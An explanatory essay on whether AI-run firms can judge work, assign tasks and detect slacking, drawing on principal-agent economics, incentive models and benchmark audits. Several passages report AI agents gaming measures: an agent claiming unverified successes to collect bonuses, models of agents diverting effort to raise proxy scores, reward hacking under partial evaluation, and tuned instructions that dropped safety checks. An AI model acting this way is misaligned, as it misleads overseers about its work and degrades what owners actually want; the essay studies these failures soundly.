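# Can AI-run companies judge work well enough to assign tasks and manage staff?

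## The automated firm and the decisions its managers must make

A fully automated firm is a company in which AI systems do all the work, including management. An AI manager is an AI system that assigns tasks, judges work, or decides on hiring, pay and dismissal, whether its workers are people or other AI systems. AI managers already exist on a small scale. In November 2026 the startup Skyfall AI launched Steve-001, a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses the startup had bought. A human owner sets the direction and approves the biggest decisions, as Stanciuc reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (2026). At a shop owned by Andon Labs, an AI manager hired the staff and had dismissed one of them by August 2026, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

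How well such systems can manage depends largely on how well they can judge work. Suppose an AI manager runs a software team of three workers, Ines, Tom and Ravi, who may be people or AI systems. A customer's payment page has broken, and one of them has to fix it today. The manager must also judge last month's work, because the workers' pay (or computing budget, for AI workers) depends on it. The manager can see from the log that Ines closed forty support tickets, Tom twelve and Ravi none. Ravi spent the month rebuilding the payment system, which includes the page that just broke. The manager has to decide who gets the urgent task, whether Tom did worse than Ines or took harder tickets, and whether Ravi was slacking, doing the job badly, or doing the team's most valuable work.

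The ticket count is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the firm wants, which is software that works and customers who stay. A rankable measure is a score accurate and comparable enough to show which of two workers did better. The ticket count is not a rankable measure as long as Tom's tickets may have been harder.

Verification means establishing whether a piece of work meets its purpose, by a test, a comparison or an expert's review. Monitoring means recording how someone works, through data such as hours, location, keystrokes, video and logs. A manager who monitors Ravi may learn that he worked all month but not whether his rebuild is any good. If a test then shows that the rebuild fails under heavy traffic, the manager still may not know whether Ravi did his best. Slacking means delivering less effort or quality than the manager asked for and the worker could have given, whatever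 the cause. To establish it, the manager needs to know both what Ravi delivered and what he could have delivered, and the second is usually much harder to find out.

### Patel's firm of copies

The principal-agent problem is economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot fully see what they do or know. The principal wants the work done, and the agent does it. (An "AI agent" is an AI system that acts with some independence, though it can also be an agent in the economist's sense.) The economist Robin Hanson describes two resulting harms in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Agents whose knowledge and actions are partly hidden can extract extra pay, which he calls agency rents. Even when they extract none, the principal may get less of what he wanted, which is agency failure.

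*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, claims that this problem disappears inside a firm made up entirely of AI systems. Patel's main example is Google, whose human chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees and so works from filtered reports and dashboards. An AI chief executive could run as many copies of itself as the firm had chips for. Those copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every proposed code change, answer every customer's message and conduct every negotiation.

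Patel proposes copying to deal with the shortage of attention, and merging to deal with knowledge that is never passed up the hierarchy. A central system, which he calls "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies and then absorb what they had learned through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Every employee would then pursue the firm's bottom line and have the judgement to see what mattered most for it.

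This is partly right, since a good deal of bad measurement in firms exists because nobody has time to look at the work. An AI manager of Patel's kind would read all fifty-two tickets and every line of Ravi's rebuild, so it would not need to count tickets. But reading everything helps only a reader who can tell good work from bad. A manager can read the number of closed tickets from the log, but has to judge whether the rebuild will hold up for two years. Patel assumes his AI managers can do this, since he imagines systems that can do basically anything a human can, with the skill and tacit knowledge of the best engineers.

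He is 25% sure that this picture roughly describes how such firms will work. In a footnote, he concedes that the principal-agent problem gets worse in one place, between the shareholders, who would know roughly nothing about the firm, and the AI chief executive and workers, who would know everything about it. He says profit and loss would remain the outside check on the firm.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) notes that the costs of coordinating human employees grow faster than headcount, which limits how large a company can get. Copies of a single AI would have the same values, or at least much closer values than different people have, so that limit would loosen. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers a version of this argument that does not need copies. Most people dislike work, but an AI system's reward function, the formula it is trained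 to satisfy, could in principle leave it no motive to shirk, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary.

But Hadfield and Koh also argue that a designer cannot write down a complete reward, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. So nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. Copies that share one objective will agree with one another, but they may not agree with the owner.

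Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, turned that gap into a model. A firm has AI capacity *A*. Its AI agent puts part of the capacity into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

*m* · Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

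Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work. The factor *m* is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide loss, a risk that grows as agents everywhere divert more capacity. The function *f* is the proxy score, which rises by less with each unit diverted. The agent diverts capacity until the next unit would add as much to expected profit if used for work as it would add to the score if diverted. It therefore diverts nothing only if the first unit would add at least as much to expected profit as to the score.

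The owner in this model knows the agent's objective exactly but still loses capacity, because the owner cannot enforce how the agent uses it. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied that the agent would divert fairly little capacity, but these answers are guesses from the kind of system whose conduct is in question. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement would work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

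Management can also fail when interests don't conflict. Stanciuc describes a case at one of Skyfall's businesses in which a growth agent assigned a routine website update to an engineering agent, which immediately sent it back. The task kept passing between them. Neither agent took responsibility, and one lacked the access to make the change. Both may have had the same goal of updating the website, but nobody decided whose job it was. The network eventually changed its own rules and gained a coordinating agent that settles such disputes.

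### The argument for keeping human judgement

The case against the fully automated firm can be set out in steps.

1. To assign tasks well and to detect slacking, a manager has to compare workers.
2. To compare workers, the manager needs a rankable measure of their work.
3. Someone has to verify that measure, or workers will game it, or it will simply be wrong.
4. Much valuable work has no measure that anyone can both rank and verify.
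5. So human judgement stays necessary for that work, and a firm without it will manage the work badly.

A manager might let workers sort themselves instead of comparing them. *MarketBench* (2026) includes a small model of this, in which a principal can either assign a task to the agent with the better average record or invite bids. With bids, the task goes to the cheapest of the agents that know they can do it, provided the price is below what the task is worth to the principal. In the model, bidding does at least as well as the alternatives, because each agent may know something about its fit for this particular task that its average record doesn't show. Tom, for example, may know that he has fixed exactly this fault before. There is no gain if the agents' estimates are only noisy versions of what the principal already knew. The manager must also still check whether the winner did the task,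 and bidding doesn't show whether Ravi slacked last month. The sections on rankings and on slacking by AI workers examine how well a manager can do with and without comparing workers.

Premise 2, that comparison requires a rankable measure, is more doubtful than it looks. Human managers constantly form overall views of people's work that no outsider could confirm from records, which economists call subjective evaluation, and they use these views to decide promotions. Perhaps an AI manager could do the same, or could watch the process closely enough to manage without scoring the result. The history of performance measurement bears on the first possibility, and the evidence on sensors and workplace monitoring bears on the second.

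Experimental evidence directly supports the claim that unverified measures fail. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) compared ways of rewarding an AI agent, including paying bonuses for unverified successes. Under that scheme, the agent claimed success and collected the bonuses. Its rate of real success differed from that of a static baseline by 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the payments left the principal far worse off. The agent was designed to respond to incentives, so the result shows how unverified pay affects such an agent, but not how common such agents are.

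A measure can also be wrong when nobody is gaming it. The economist Christian Catalini told MIT Sloan that without investment in verification "we're accumulating hidden risk", and compared that risk to technical debt, the software shortcuts that somebody has to fix later. Two separate sections cover how well anyone can check finished work and what checking costs.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and in particular on the word "much". *What AI agents change about work* (2026), a set of town-hall slides from the office of Senator Josh Becker in California, draws on a paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu. It reduces the idea to the rule that machines can take tasks that are measurable and give feedback, while value remains in the tasks that are not measurable. The rule doesn't quantify how much work falls on each side, and it treats the boundary as fixed when it often isn't. Nobody can score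 Ravi's rebuild in time for this month's review, but in two years the number of payment failures will be a fairly good measure of it. Other work might be measurable at once if the firm were willing to pay three experts to examine it. Excluding work that is only slow or expensive to measure leaves the work that has no measure at all, and there may be less of it than the argument needs.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that people judge unmeasurable work better than AI systems do. If nobody can verify the quality of Ravi's design, nobody can verify the human manager's opinion of it either. That opinion might still be better than an AI system's, but the lack of a measure is not evidence that it is. The conclusion therefore needs evidence from the record of AI managers so far and from research on what human managers add.

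Informed people disagree about whether AI will replace managers. Virginia Minni, who studies managers at the University of Chicago, told Chicago Booth to expect "AI-assisted managers", not firms without managers. *Looking back from 2041*, a scenario explicitly not offered as a prediction, describes companies that automate whole layers of management during the 2030s but keep human boards, and human employees for tasks that suit people. A reader's comment on the scenario makes a point that is probably more useful: management consists of many different tasks, and a system that allocates work or tracks a timeline may be good enough to use long before one that sets strategy.

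### People, AI workers and mixed teams

The answer may also depend on whom the AI manages, and evidence from one kind of team often fails to carry over to another.

An AI manager that supervises people must deal with workers who get tired, have private lives and can quit or sue. Partly automated supervision is already widespread. OnLabor describes systems in franchised hotels, restaurants and cleaning firms that recognise people and objects in video feeds, assign tasks, require workers to prove they have finished, detect broken rules and alert managers. Firms that use AI to manage people still face the usual principal-agent problem with human workers, which Patel's argument does not address.

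An AI manager can do things with AI workers that no employer can do with a person. It can give the same task to five copies and compare the results, keep a complete log of every step, or copy whichever worker did best. If the workers are identical copies with identical instructions, the manager has little need to rank them and mainly has to choose between versions. This arrangement is vulnerable to shared errors, the mistakes that a worker and its checker tend to make on the same cases. Hadfield and Koh warn that when firms make many copies of one agent, its mistakes do not average out. If Ravi and his manager run on the same model, the manager is more likely to miss any flaw that Ravi missed in the payment system.

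Teams that mix people and AI agents also raise the question of whether both are treated fairly. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), which proposes an AI "Manager Agent" for such teams, lists several ways this could go wrong. A manager that learns from historical data might pick up a spurious correlation and keep giving the desirable tasks, those that teach a worker the most, to AI agents or to one group of people. When a workflow fails, the human who had the last task may be unfairly blamed. Tracking that doesn't burden an AI worker is also an intrusion for a person. If Ines is an AI system and Ravi is a person, the manager has a full record of her month and only fragments of his, so a comparison between them will partly reflect how much the manager could see.

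## Why firms measure work, and what goes wrong when they measure it badly

A baker who sells her own loaves needs no manager to measure her work, because her customers do it when they pay. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist largely because much work can't be measured this way. In their example of what they called team production, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together. The number of crates they load doesn't show how much of the lifting each man did. If one man eases off, he alone benefits from the easier work, while both men share the loss.

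Alchian and Demsetz's solution was for one person to specialise in monitoring the others. The monitor observes what each worker contributes, sets pay accordingly and can replace people. He keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else, which gives him a reason not to slack either. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) acknowledges that economists later came to prefer other explanations of why firms exist, but its own theory brings the cost of measurement back in.

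A firm can have its workers monitor each other instead of giving one person the job. *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) describes an auction website that hires online workers to flag obscene images and can't afford to check their answers. The firm also gives some of each worker's images to a second worker, and pays only if the two agree on all the shared images. This suits work that a firm can cheaply order twice. Few firms would pay two people to rebuild the same payment system, though with AI workers the second attempt might cost little.

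### Sharing the output of a team

Suppose nobody monitors Ines, Tom and Ravi, and they split their earnings equally. A partner who supplies effort *e* adds *e* to the team's output and bears an effort cost of *e*²/2. The team does best if each partner supplies effort 1, where a little more effort would cost as much as it adds. But each of *n* equal partners receives only 1/*n* of what their extra effort adds, so each stops at *e* = 1/*n*. With three partners, each supplies a third of the efficient effort, and the team's output minus effort costs is 0.83 instead of 1.5.

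No rule that shares out exactly what a team earns can produce efficient effort. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, identified the free-rider problem behind this result, and Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the full proof. To deter Ines from slacking slightly, a small drop in output has to cut her pay by at least as much as she gains by slacking. Since nobody can tell who slacked, the same drop must also cut Tom's and Ravi's pay by enough to deter them. Total pay would have to fall by about three times the lost output, but a team that shares out exactly what it earns can cut total pay only by the amount of the lost output.

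Holmstrom's solution is an owner who can withhold money from the team. Say the owner pays each of three workers 0.6 if output reaches 3, and nothing otherwise. Full effort costs each worker 0.5, so each gains 0.1 by working as long as the others do, and the owner keeps 1.2. The owner only needs to measure total output and doesn't have to watch anyone.

The scheme is fragile, however. If Ines expects the other two to do nothing, she should do nothing as well, because reaching the target alone would take more effort than her bonus is worth. The owner also does better when output just misses the target than when the team meets it, because nobody gets a bonus for a near miss. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that the result doesn't generally hold for workers who dislike risk.

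Free riding is much less of a problem in one kind of team. *The O ring theory* considers products that a single failure ruins, as one bad component can ruin a machine. A worker who slacks on such a team can't count on the others' efforts to get paid, because the whole team is certain to lose its pay.

### How strongly to reward a noisy measure

Now suppose the firm can measure each worker separately, but only with error. The standard model has a measure *x* equal to effort plus noise, *x* = *e* + ε, where the noise has variance σ². The firm pays a fixed sum *a* plus a bonus rate *b* on the measure, so pay is *a* + *bx*. Effort costs the worker *ce*²/2, and *r* is the worker's dislike of risk. The guaranteed sum that the worker would find as good as this risky job is

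*a* + *be* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²σ²/2

The last term accounts for risk. A higher bonus rate makes more of the worker's income depend on luck, and the worker will leave unless the firm compensates for that.

The worker picks the effort that maximises this expression, which is *e* = *b*/*c*. The firm and the worker together gain the output, minus the cost of effort and the price of risk. (The fixed sum *a* only moves money between them, so it cancels.) With *b*/*c* in place of *e*, their joint gain is

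*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²σ²/2

It peaks where 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rb*σ² = 0, which gives the best bonus rate:

*b* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²)

When *r* = 2, *c* = 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, *b* = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the worker keeps half of every measured unit. If the variance rises to 4.5, *b* falls to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Effort equals *b*/*c*, so it also falls to a fifth of its earlier level. The workers are equally able and willing in both cases, and effort differs only because the second measure is noisier.

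At the best bonus rate, the joint gain is *b*/(2*c*). With the same numbers as before, that is 0.25 for the better measure and 0.05 for the worse one, so a firm should be willing to pay up to 0.2 per worker for the better measure. With no noise, the gain would be 0.5.

### The work that the measure leaves out

The formula assumes that the measure, however noisy, covers everything the firm wants. Ravi's ticket count doesn't, and a precise count of the wrong thing can do more damage than a noisy one. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled jobs with several tasks, only some of which the firm can measure. Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

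A strong incentive for one task can lower the total value of an employee's work. Suppose Tom will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed salary, and doesn't mind how he divides his time between closing tickets and tracing recurring faults to their cause so that they stop generating tickets. Each activity is worth ten times the square root of the hours he spends on it. If his manager asks for four hours of each, the firm gets 20 + 20 = 40. If the firm then adds a generous bonus per ticket, Tom works ten hours, a quarter more than before, and spends them all on tickets. The firm now gets 31.6, about a fifth less than before, and that is without subtracting the bonus.

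Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker version for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how courteous or attentive to detail the builder is. If the unmeasured part is essential and both parts draw on the same attention, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The result assumes the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee, which Holmstrom and Milgrom think is true of many people up to a point.

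In less extreme cases, the firm should reduce the bonus rate by the value of the other work it displaces. Suppose an extra unit of effort on tickets is worth 1 but takes 0.6 units of effort away from tracing faults, which is also worth 1 per unit. For a worker indifferent to risk, the best bonus rate on tickets is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, even if the ticket count is perfectly accurate. If closing tickets instead made faults easier to trace, the best rate would be above 1.

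Some of the evidence they cite fits the theory well. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff rather than independent agents on commission was how hard it was to measure individual sales. Fast-food franchisees, who owned their restaurants and paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, had very strong incentives, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The theory explains this difference by the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A franchisee bears the loss if that value falls, so the company can safely leave him with strong incentives to sell, whereas a salaried manager with a sales bonus might let the restaurant deteriorate.

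All this weakens the premise that a manager needs a measure to rank work by. Firms often have a usable score but choose not to base pay on it. Instead, they use a fixed wage, instructions and a manager's overall judgement. A later section discusses how far an AI system could supply that judgement.

Two other substitutes require no judgement of the finished work. A firm can restrict what else workers may do on company time, and according to the theory, these restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. It can also redesign jobs, putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. Ines could then earn a bonus for tickets while Ravi worked only on the rebuild for a flat salary. An AI manager could use both tools more freely than a human one, because it can block access to a system by changing a line of configuration and can split one job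 into two without persuading anyone to change roles.

### Paying by rank

Some managers can't say how much a worker produced but can say who produced more. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked whether that is enough. Two workers compete for a larger prize *W*₁ and a smaller one *W*₂, fixed in advance. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the higher output wins, by whatever margin. A little more effort raises a worker's chance of winning by *g*(0), which measures how likely the two are to be so close that a little effort decides the matter. Each worker therefore raises effort until its extra cost equals

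(*W*₁ − *W*₂) · *g*(0)

If a unit of output is worth *V*, the firm gets efficient effort by setting the gap between the prizes at *V*/*g*(0). When workers are indifferent to risk, the contest then produces the same effort as paying each worker the full value of their output.

With normally distributed luck, the right gap is 2σ√π · *V*. For the two noise levels used above, 0.5 and 4.5, and *V* = 1, the gap is about 2.5 and 7.5. A noisier contest needs bigger prizes because effort has less influence on who wins. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day they are promoted to president, even though their skills haven't tripled. The president's salary motivates everyone below who hopes to get it.

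Rankings are also cheaper than scores when output is hard to quantify, and they remove the effect of luck that all the workers share. If a bad software release made everyone's tickets harder this month, it doesn't change who did best. According to *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, when workers dislike risk, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament if there is no shared shock, but the tournament does better if the shared shock is variable enough.

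The contest works only if the workers compete, so Lazear and Rosen assume that they don't communicate or collude. Two evenly matched workers who both try hard each win half the time. If they agree to do nothing, each still wins half the time and saves the effort, while the firm pays the same prizes and gets nothing for them.

The other danger is sabotage. Lowering a rival's output by one unit improves a worker's chances as much as producing one more unit, so a worker will do whichever is easier. Tom might keep quiet about a fix that would save Ines a day. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that some compression of pay among workers whom the firm compares with one another is efficient, because it reduces such behaviour. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* finds that a firm can gain by committing to pay all team members the same, even when their abilities and contributions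 differ. But the gap between the prizes motivates workers, so a firm that narrows it to stop sabotage has to accept less work or motivate people another way.

### What changes when the workers are AI systems

AI workers don't live on their pay, and unless somebody trains them to, they have no reason to dislike risk. With *r* = 0, the formula gives *b* = 1 whatever the noise. The standard reason for weak incentives disappears. (Noise still matters in training, but for a different reason: a noisier reward means that the system needs more examples to learn the same thing.)

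The team problem also looks easier with AI agents. Three human partners can't each receive the full value of what the team earns, because the team doesn't earn enough to pay all three that much. But a reward in training is only a number, so a designer can credit each of three AI agents with the team's entire output. The proof about sharing rules then doesn't apply, because the rewards no longer have to add up to the output.

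Whether AI workers free ride seems to depend on the model and on what it has been told to value. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned Holmstrom's problem into a text game. An agent can either answer an easy question for a private reward of 0.35 or pay a fee to look up a hidden danger in another agent's case. In the main test of incentives, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that looking up the danger always brought the team success, worth 1 in total. If the fee is 0.20, an agent that helps gives up 0.55, counting the lost private reward, and receives only 0.50 as its half of the team's success. Helping is therefore well worth it for the team but leaves the helper slightly worse off.

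OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. The share of the team's reward at which it switched to helping differed from the predicted share by 0.013 on average, and it went from never helping just below the point of indifference to always helping just above it. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly as close to the prediction. But Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its reward, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so these weren't mistakes in arithmetic. Their written explanations sometimes mentioned the lost reward and put the other agent's safety first.

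Staffing a firm with Fable 5 would not guarantee cooperation. In the full game, without a scripted partner, the model looked up the danger 55.6% of the time when looking was free and 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15. Its team never succeeded at any fee. An owner who wants AI workers to cooperate would have to test for it in something close to the actual job.

The multitask problem also applies when the workers are AIs. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion, as the builder's contract shows. The problem requires limited effort, several things worth doing, and pressure on only some of them. Training creates that pressure without pay, and so does keeping whichever version of a model scores best. AI researchers have already adopted the framework. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) cites 2020 work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell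 on rewards that leave out part of what people want.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, work the argument out for AI agents. An agent divides a fixed budget of computation among several qualities of its output, of which the evaluation covers only some. Let *w* be how much the owner values a quality, *r* now the weight the evaluation gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour and the owner's real goals don't. The agent acts as if a quality had this weight:

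- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)*w* if it doesn't

The qualities that aren't evaluated always fall furthest short of what the owner wants. This reduces value, but the size of the loss varies. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, only one is evaluated (with *r* = *w* = 1), and each yields the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of 100 units of effort is 50 and 50. At λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 on the evaluated quality and 20 on the other, and the owner loses about 5% of the value. At λ = 0.9, the split is 99 and 1, and the owner loses 23%.

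Distortion is inevitable under the theorem, but whether an owner should worry about it depends on λ. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. An agent that has fully absorbed the owner's goals would have λ = 0 and no distortion, but the theorem excludes that case by assumption.

They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents acquire tools. Each tool adds something to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of all pairs interact, ten tools create 19 things to check and a hundred tools create 1,090. A firm that can run only one check per tool covers 53% of them with ten tools and 9% with a hundred. The count probably overstates the problem, because a single test of the finished product can catch faults in many interactions at once. If a test customer can pay on Ravi's new page, dozens of connections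 between parts must be working. But that test doesn't show whether the page will be easy to maintain.

AI-run companies can use tournaments too. An AI manager can give a task to five versions of a worker and make more copies of the best one, so copying replaces the prize. In Lazear and Rosen's contest between equals, the winner is the luckier worker, which does no harm because the contest is meant to make both work hard. But if an AI manager uses the same ranking to find a better worker, it may only be picking the luckiest one.

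### Why profit can't replace the other measures

A believer in the fully automated firm can reply that the owner wants profit, profit is measurable, and a firm whose internal scores are wrong will lose money until it changes them or closes. Patel relies on this outside check and takes the idea from the writer Gwern Branwen.

Branwen's essay, *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes firms as learning at two levels. The outer measure, whether the firm makes money or goes bankrupt, is slow but accurate. The inner measures, such as the number of daily users, are faster and guide everyday decisions, but may be badly wrong. The outer measure keeps the inner ones from going too far wrong. A firm that planned everything internally and never faced the outer measure could keep hitting its targets indefinitely while producing nothing that anybody wanted.

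This supports the reply up to a point, because it gives a fully automated firm a standard of success that needs no human judgement inside the firm. But Branwen's argument is equally about how little a firm can learn from the outer measure. He imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. After millions or billions of decisions over many years, it receives one bit of information about all of them. It can't tell from that bit whether it hired the wrong accountant, spent too little on research, or was unlucky with a war. The feedback can also be slow, as he notes that Sears took decades to fail.

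Profit figures arrive more often than bankruptcies, but they are noisy. Suppose a better way of assigning tasks raises a shop's weekly profit by 1%, while other causes make that profit vary from week to week with a standard deviation of about 10%. Detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,570 weeks of results for each method, old and new. Two shops, one using each method, would need about thirty years. A chain with 1,570 shops on each method could do it in a week, if the shops' profits varied independently.

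That arithmetic favours large automated firms, which could run the same AI manager in thousands of places and change one thing at a time. Branwen observes that ordinary companies hardly improve by natural selection because they can't copy themselves, and *What fully automated firms will look like* replies that AI firms could copy themselves. But copying managers doesn't bring in more customers, and it doesn't help with decisions that a firm makes only once, like Ravi's rebuild, or decisions whose results take years to appear.

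Even a perfectly accurate profit figure doesn't show how much each person contributed. Suppose the team makes a profit of 90 and would make nothing if Ines, Tom or Ravi left, because customers need a working payment page, somebody to answer their questions and somebody to fix faults. If each person's contribution is the profit the firm would lose without them, each contributed 90, and the total is 270, three times the actual profit. A manager could split the 90 equally or use a more elaborate formula, but that formula would depend on what each smaller team would have earned, and the accounts record only what the full team earned.

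AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and they can handle it by brute force. Branwen quotes a tutorial by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on teaching a program to play the video game Pong. The program plays 100 games of 200 moves each and wins, say, 12. The method then marks all 2,400 moves in the games it won as good and all 17,600 moves in the games it lost as bad, even the excellent ones. Over enough games the errors average out, because good moves turn up somewhat more often in victories. This works because losing a game of Pong does almost no harm.

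An accurate measure of results can also reward a method that stops working when conditions change. In one of Malenfant's experiments, an automatic procedure rewrote the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which agents looked up hidden dangers fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the games used for tuning, the most attractive-looking option was always the dangerous one, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. When Malenfant changed it, the success rate fell to 12.5% in one version and zero in another. A manager who looked only at the score would have dropped the checks the team later needed.

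Profit has a similar weakness. It is the outer measure only in the long run. Over a month or a year it is another proxy, because accounts don't record most changes in the value of the firm's assets. If Ravi stops maintaining the payment system and closes tickets instead, this quarter's profit may well rise. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze this case and find that an employee's incentives to produce should be weak when nobody can measure how well he looks after the asset.

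Profit's remaining role is to correct the other measures occasionally. Branwen's example is a system that DeepMind trained to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. The real goal was to win, but a win or loss gives too little information about individual moves, so each of 30 agents learned from points it earned during play. An outer process then replaced agents that lost matches with altered copies of those that won, and adjusted the rewards the agents learned from. Those rewards could be wrong for a while, because losing matches eventually eliminated the bad ones.

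An automated firm could copy this design, and Patel suggests something similar, in which departments that perform well receive more capital and computing power. The firm would still need internal scores for daily use, and wrong scores would lose it customers before the errors showed up in its profits. The design would also create a tournament between departments, in which a department could gain by holding back another's work as well as by improving its own.

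## How finished work can be checked, and how often the checks are wrong

A check on finished work can pass bad work (a false positive) or reject good work (a false negative). When workers rarely produce bad work, a rejection is weaker evidence that a piece is bad. Suppose 90 of every 100 pieces are good, and a check misses 20% of the bad pieces and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. It rejects 8 bad pieces and 9 good ones, so just over half of the rejected work is good. If only 50 of the 100 pieces were good, the same check would reject 40 bad pieces and 5 good ones.

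Methods for checking finished work range from ones that answer a narrow question with near certainty to ones that come closer to measuring what the owner wants but are more likely to be wrong.

### Proofs and automated tests

A formal proof is the strongest check. Somebody writes in a logical language exactly what a program must do, and the worker supplies a proof that the program does it for every possible input. Software called a proof checker then checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. The manager doesn't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it, which is useful if the worker is an AI system. The method suits mathematics, cryptography, chip design and small programs in which a mistake would do serious damage.

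A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be useless if the specification is incomplete. Suppose a manager wants a program that sorts payments by date, and specifies only that the output must be in date order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same payments as the input, and noticing that omission takes someone who knows what the list is for. For most office work, nobody could write a full specification, since no formula defines, for example, a persuasive sales letter.

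Automated tests are weaker because they try only some inputs. The tester writes down a case and the expected result, such as a payment page refusing an expired card, then runs the program to see whether it passes. Tests work for anything a computer can run, including spreadsheets and data processing. They pass bad work when nobody thought of the case that breaks it. They also reject good work when they require something the worker wasn't asked to do.

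The second error was common in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for a year and a half to compare their models. In each problem, the model receives the code of an open-source project and a description of a real fault in it, and has to repair the fault without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

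In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One set tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One project had fixed three faults in a single change, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the models covered only one.

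OpenAI audited only problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole set. But the 82 faulty problems it found make up 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. By then, faulty tests probably caused most of the remaining failures, as one would expect when the workers are good and the check is imperfect.

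### Comparing work with a known answer

A manager can mix items with known answers into the work and use the worker's accuracy on them to estimate their accuracy on the rest. This suits jobs with many similar items, such as labelling images, transcribing recordings or classifying invoices.

The manager has to choose carefully which items with known answers to use as checks. On the auction website that Bohren and Kravitz describe, about 5% of images are obscene, so a worker who approves everything without looking is right about 95% of the time. If the manager checks him on ten of these known images drawn at random, he has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting them all right and passing. If five of the ten are obscene, he will get those five wrong and fail.

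The method also fails if the worker has already seen the answers. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code of the original human fix when given a short fragment of one problem's description. The tests for another problem required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 supplied it because it had learned the release notes for a later version of the software. A firm that tests AI workers on its own past projects could have the same problem if those projects are public or if it trained the workers on its own records.

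### Duplicate work and shared errors

If nobody knows the answer, the manager can order the work twice and compare. Bohren and Kravitz work out what this takes on the auction website, where looking at an image costs a worker two cents' worth of time. Suppose two workers get every image, and each receives a wage *w* only if they agree. If the other worker looks, a worker who also looks will always agree with him and earns *w* − 0.02. A worker who approves the image without looking agrees 95% of the time and earns 0.95*w* on average. Looking therefore pays only if

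0.05*w* ≥ 0.02

The wage has to be at least 40 cents, twenty times the cost of the effort. The website pays two workers, so each image costs at least 80 cents.

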